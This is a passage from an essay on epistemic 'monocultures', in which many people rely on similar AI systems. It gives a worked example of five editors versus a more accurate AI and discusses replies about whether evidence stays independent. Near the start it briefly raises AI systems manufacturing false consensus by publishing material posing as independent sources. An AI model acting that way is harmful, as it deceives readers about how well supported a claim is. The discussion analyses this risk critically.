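Marchal and colleagues worry about epistemic "monocultures". If most people rely on systems with similar training data and objectives, they may gather information, frame problems and assess evidence in the same way. Systems could also create a false consensus by publishing material that seems to come from several independent sources, and a chatbot might then cite a claim that began as another chatbot's mistake.

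A source that is more accurate than any member of a group can still make the group less accurate. For example, five newspaper editors have to decide whether a claim is true. Each editor is right 80% of the time, and an AI system is right 90% of the time. The editors' and the system's errors are all independent.

| How the editors decide | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, without the system | 94% |
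| Everyone adopts the system's answer | 90% |
| They vote first, and follow the system only if they split 3–2 | 97% |

Each editor who copies the system becomes more accurate, but the group becomes less accurate. Its agreement also becomes much less informative. If five independent editors all call a claim true, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 1,024. If all five copy the system, the factor is only 9. A reader who saw the same verdict in five newspapers might not know whether the editors had reached it independently. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Firms that use the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement.

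One reply is that people weren't independent before AI systems either. Newspapers share wire reports, doctors read the same guidelines, and most people who search the web use the same search engine. It is therefore fair to compare AI systems with these habits, not with five editors who never talk. AI systems also still disagree. Grok and Perplexity sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same post, so users who consult both may realize there is something to investigate.

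A better reply is that a shared system needn't make the evidence less independent. Researchers in Denmark, Japan and Poland tested the MMR vaccine separately, and their studies remain separate however many people read about them through one chatbot. A user can get most of what she needs if the chatbot tells her how many separate groups have tested a claim and she doesn't count answers from other people's chatbots as further support. This reply is weaker if researchers also start using the same few systems to design and analyse their studies, because an error in one system could then affect studies in every country.

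Given the last row of the table, editors, doctors and members of assessment panels could record their own judgement as a precaution before they consult an AI system. This wouldn't help laypeople much on technical questions, because they often make the same mistakes in their first judgements.

A developer can still change the answer that millions of people receive at once. This is useful when the old answer was wrong, since a correction can reach everyone the same day. But a company, or a government pressuring it, could replace a correct answer just as quickly. When officials rewrote the CDC's page, anyone could compare it with an archived copy, but chatbots write a new answer for each user, so there is no single page to archive. Marchal and colleagues propose that developers publicly log significant model updates and retract false outputs. Outsiders could also repeat Full Fact's daily questions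 over a longer period and publish the answers.
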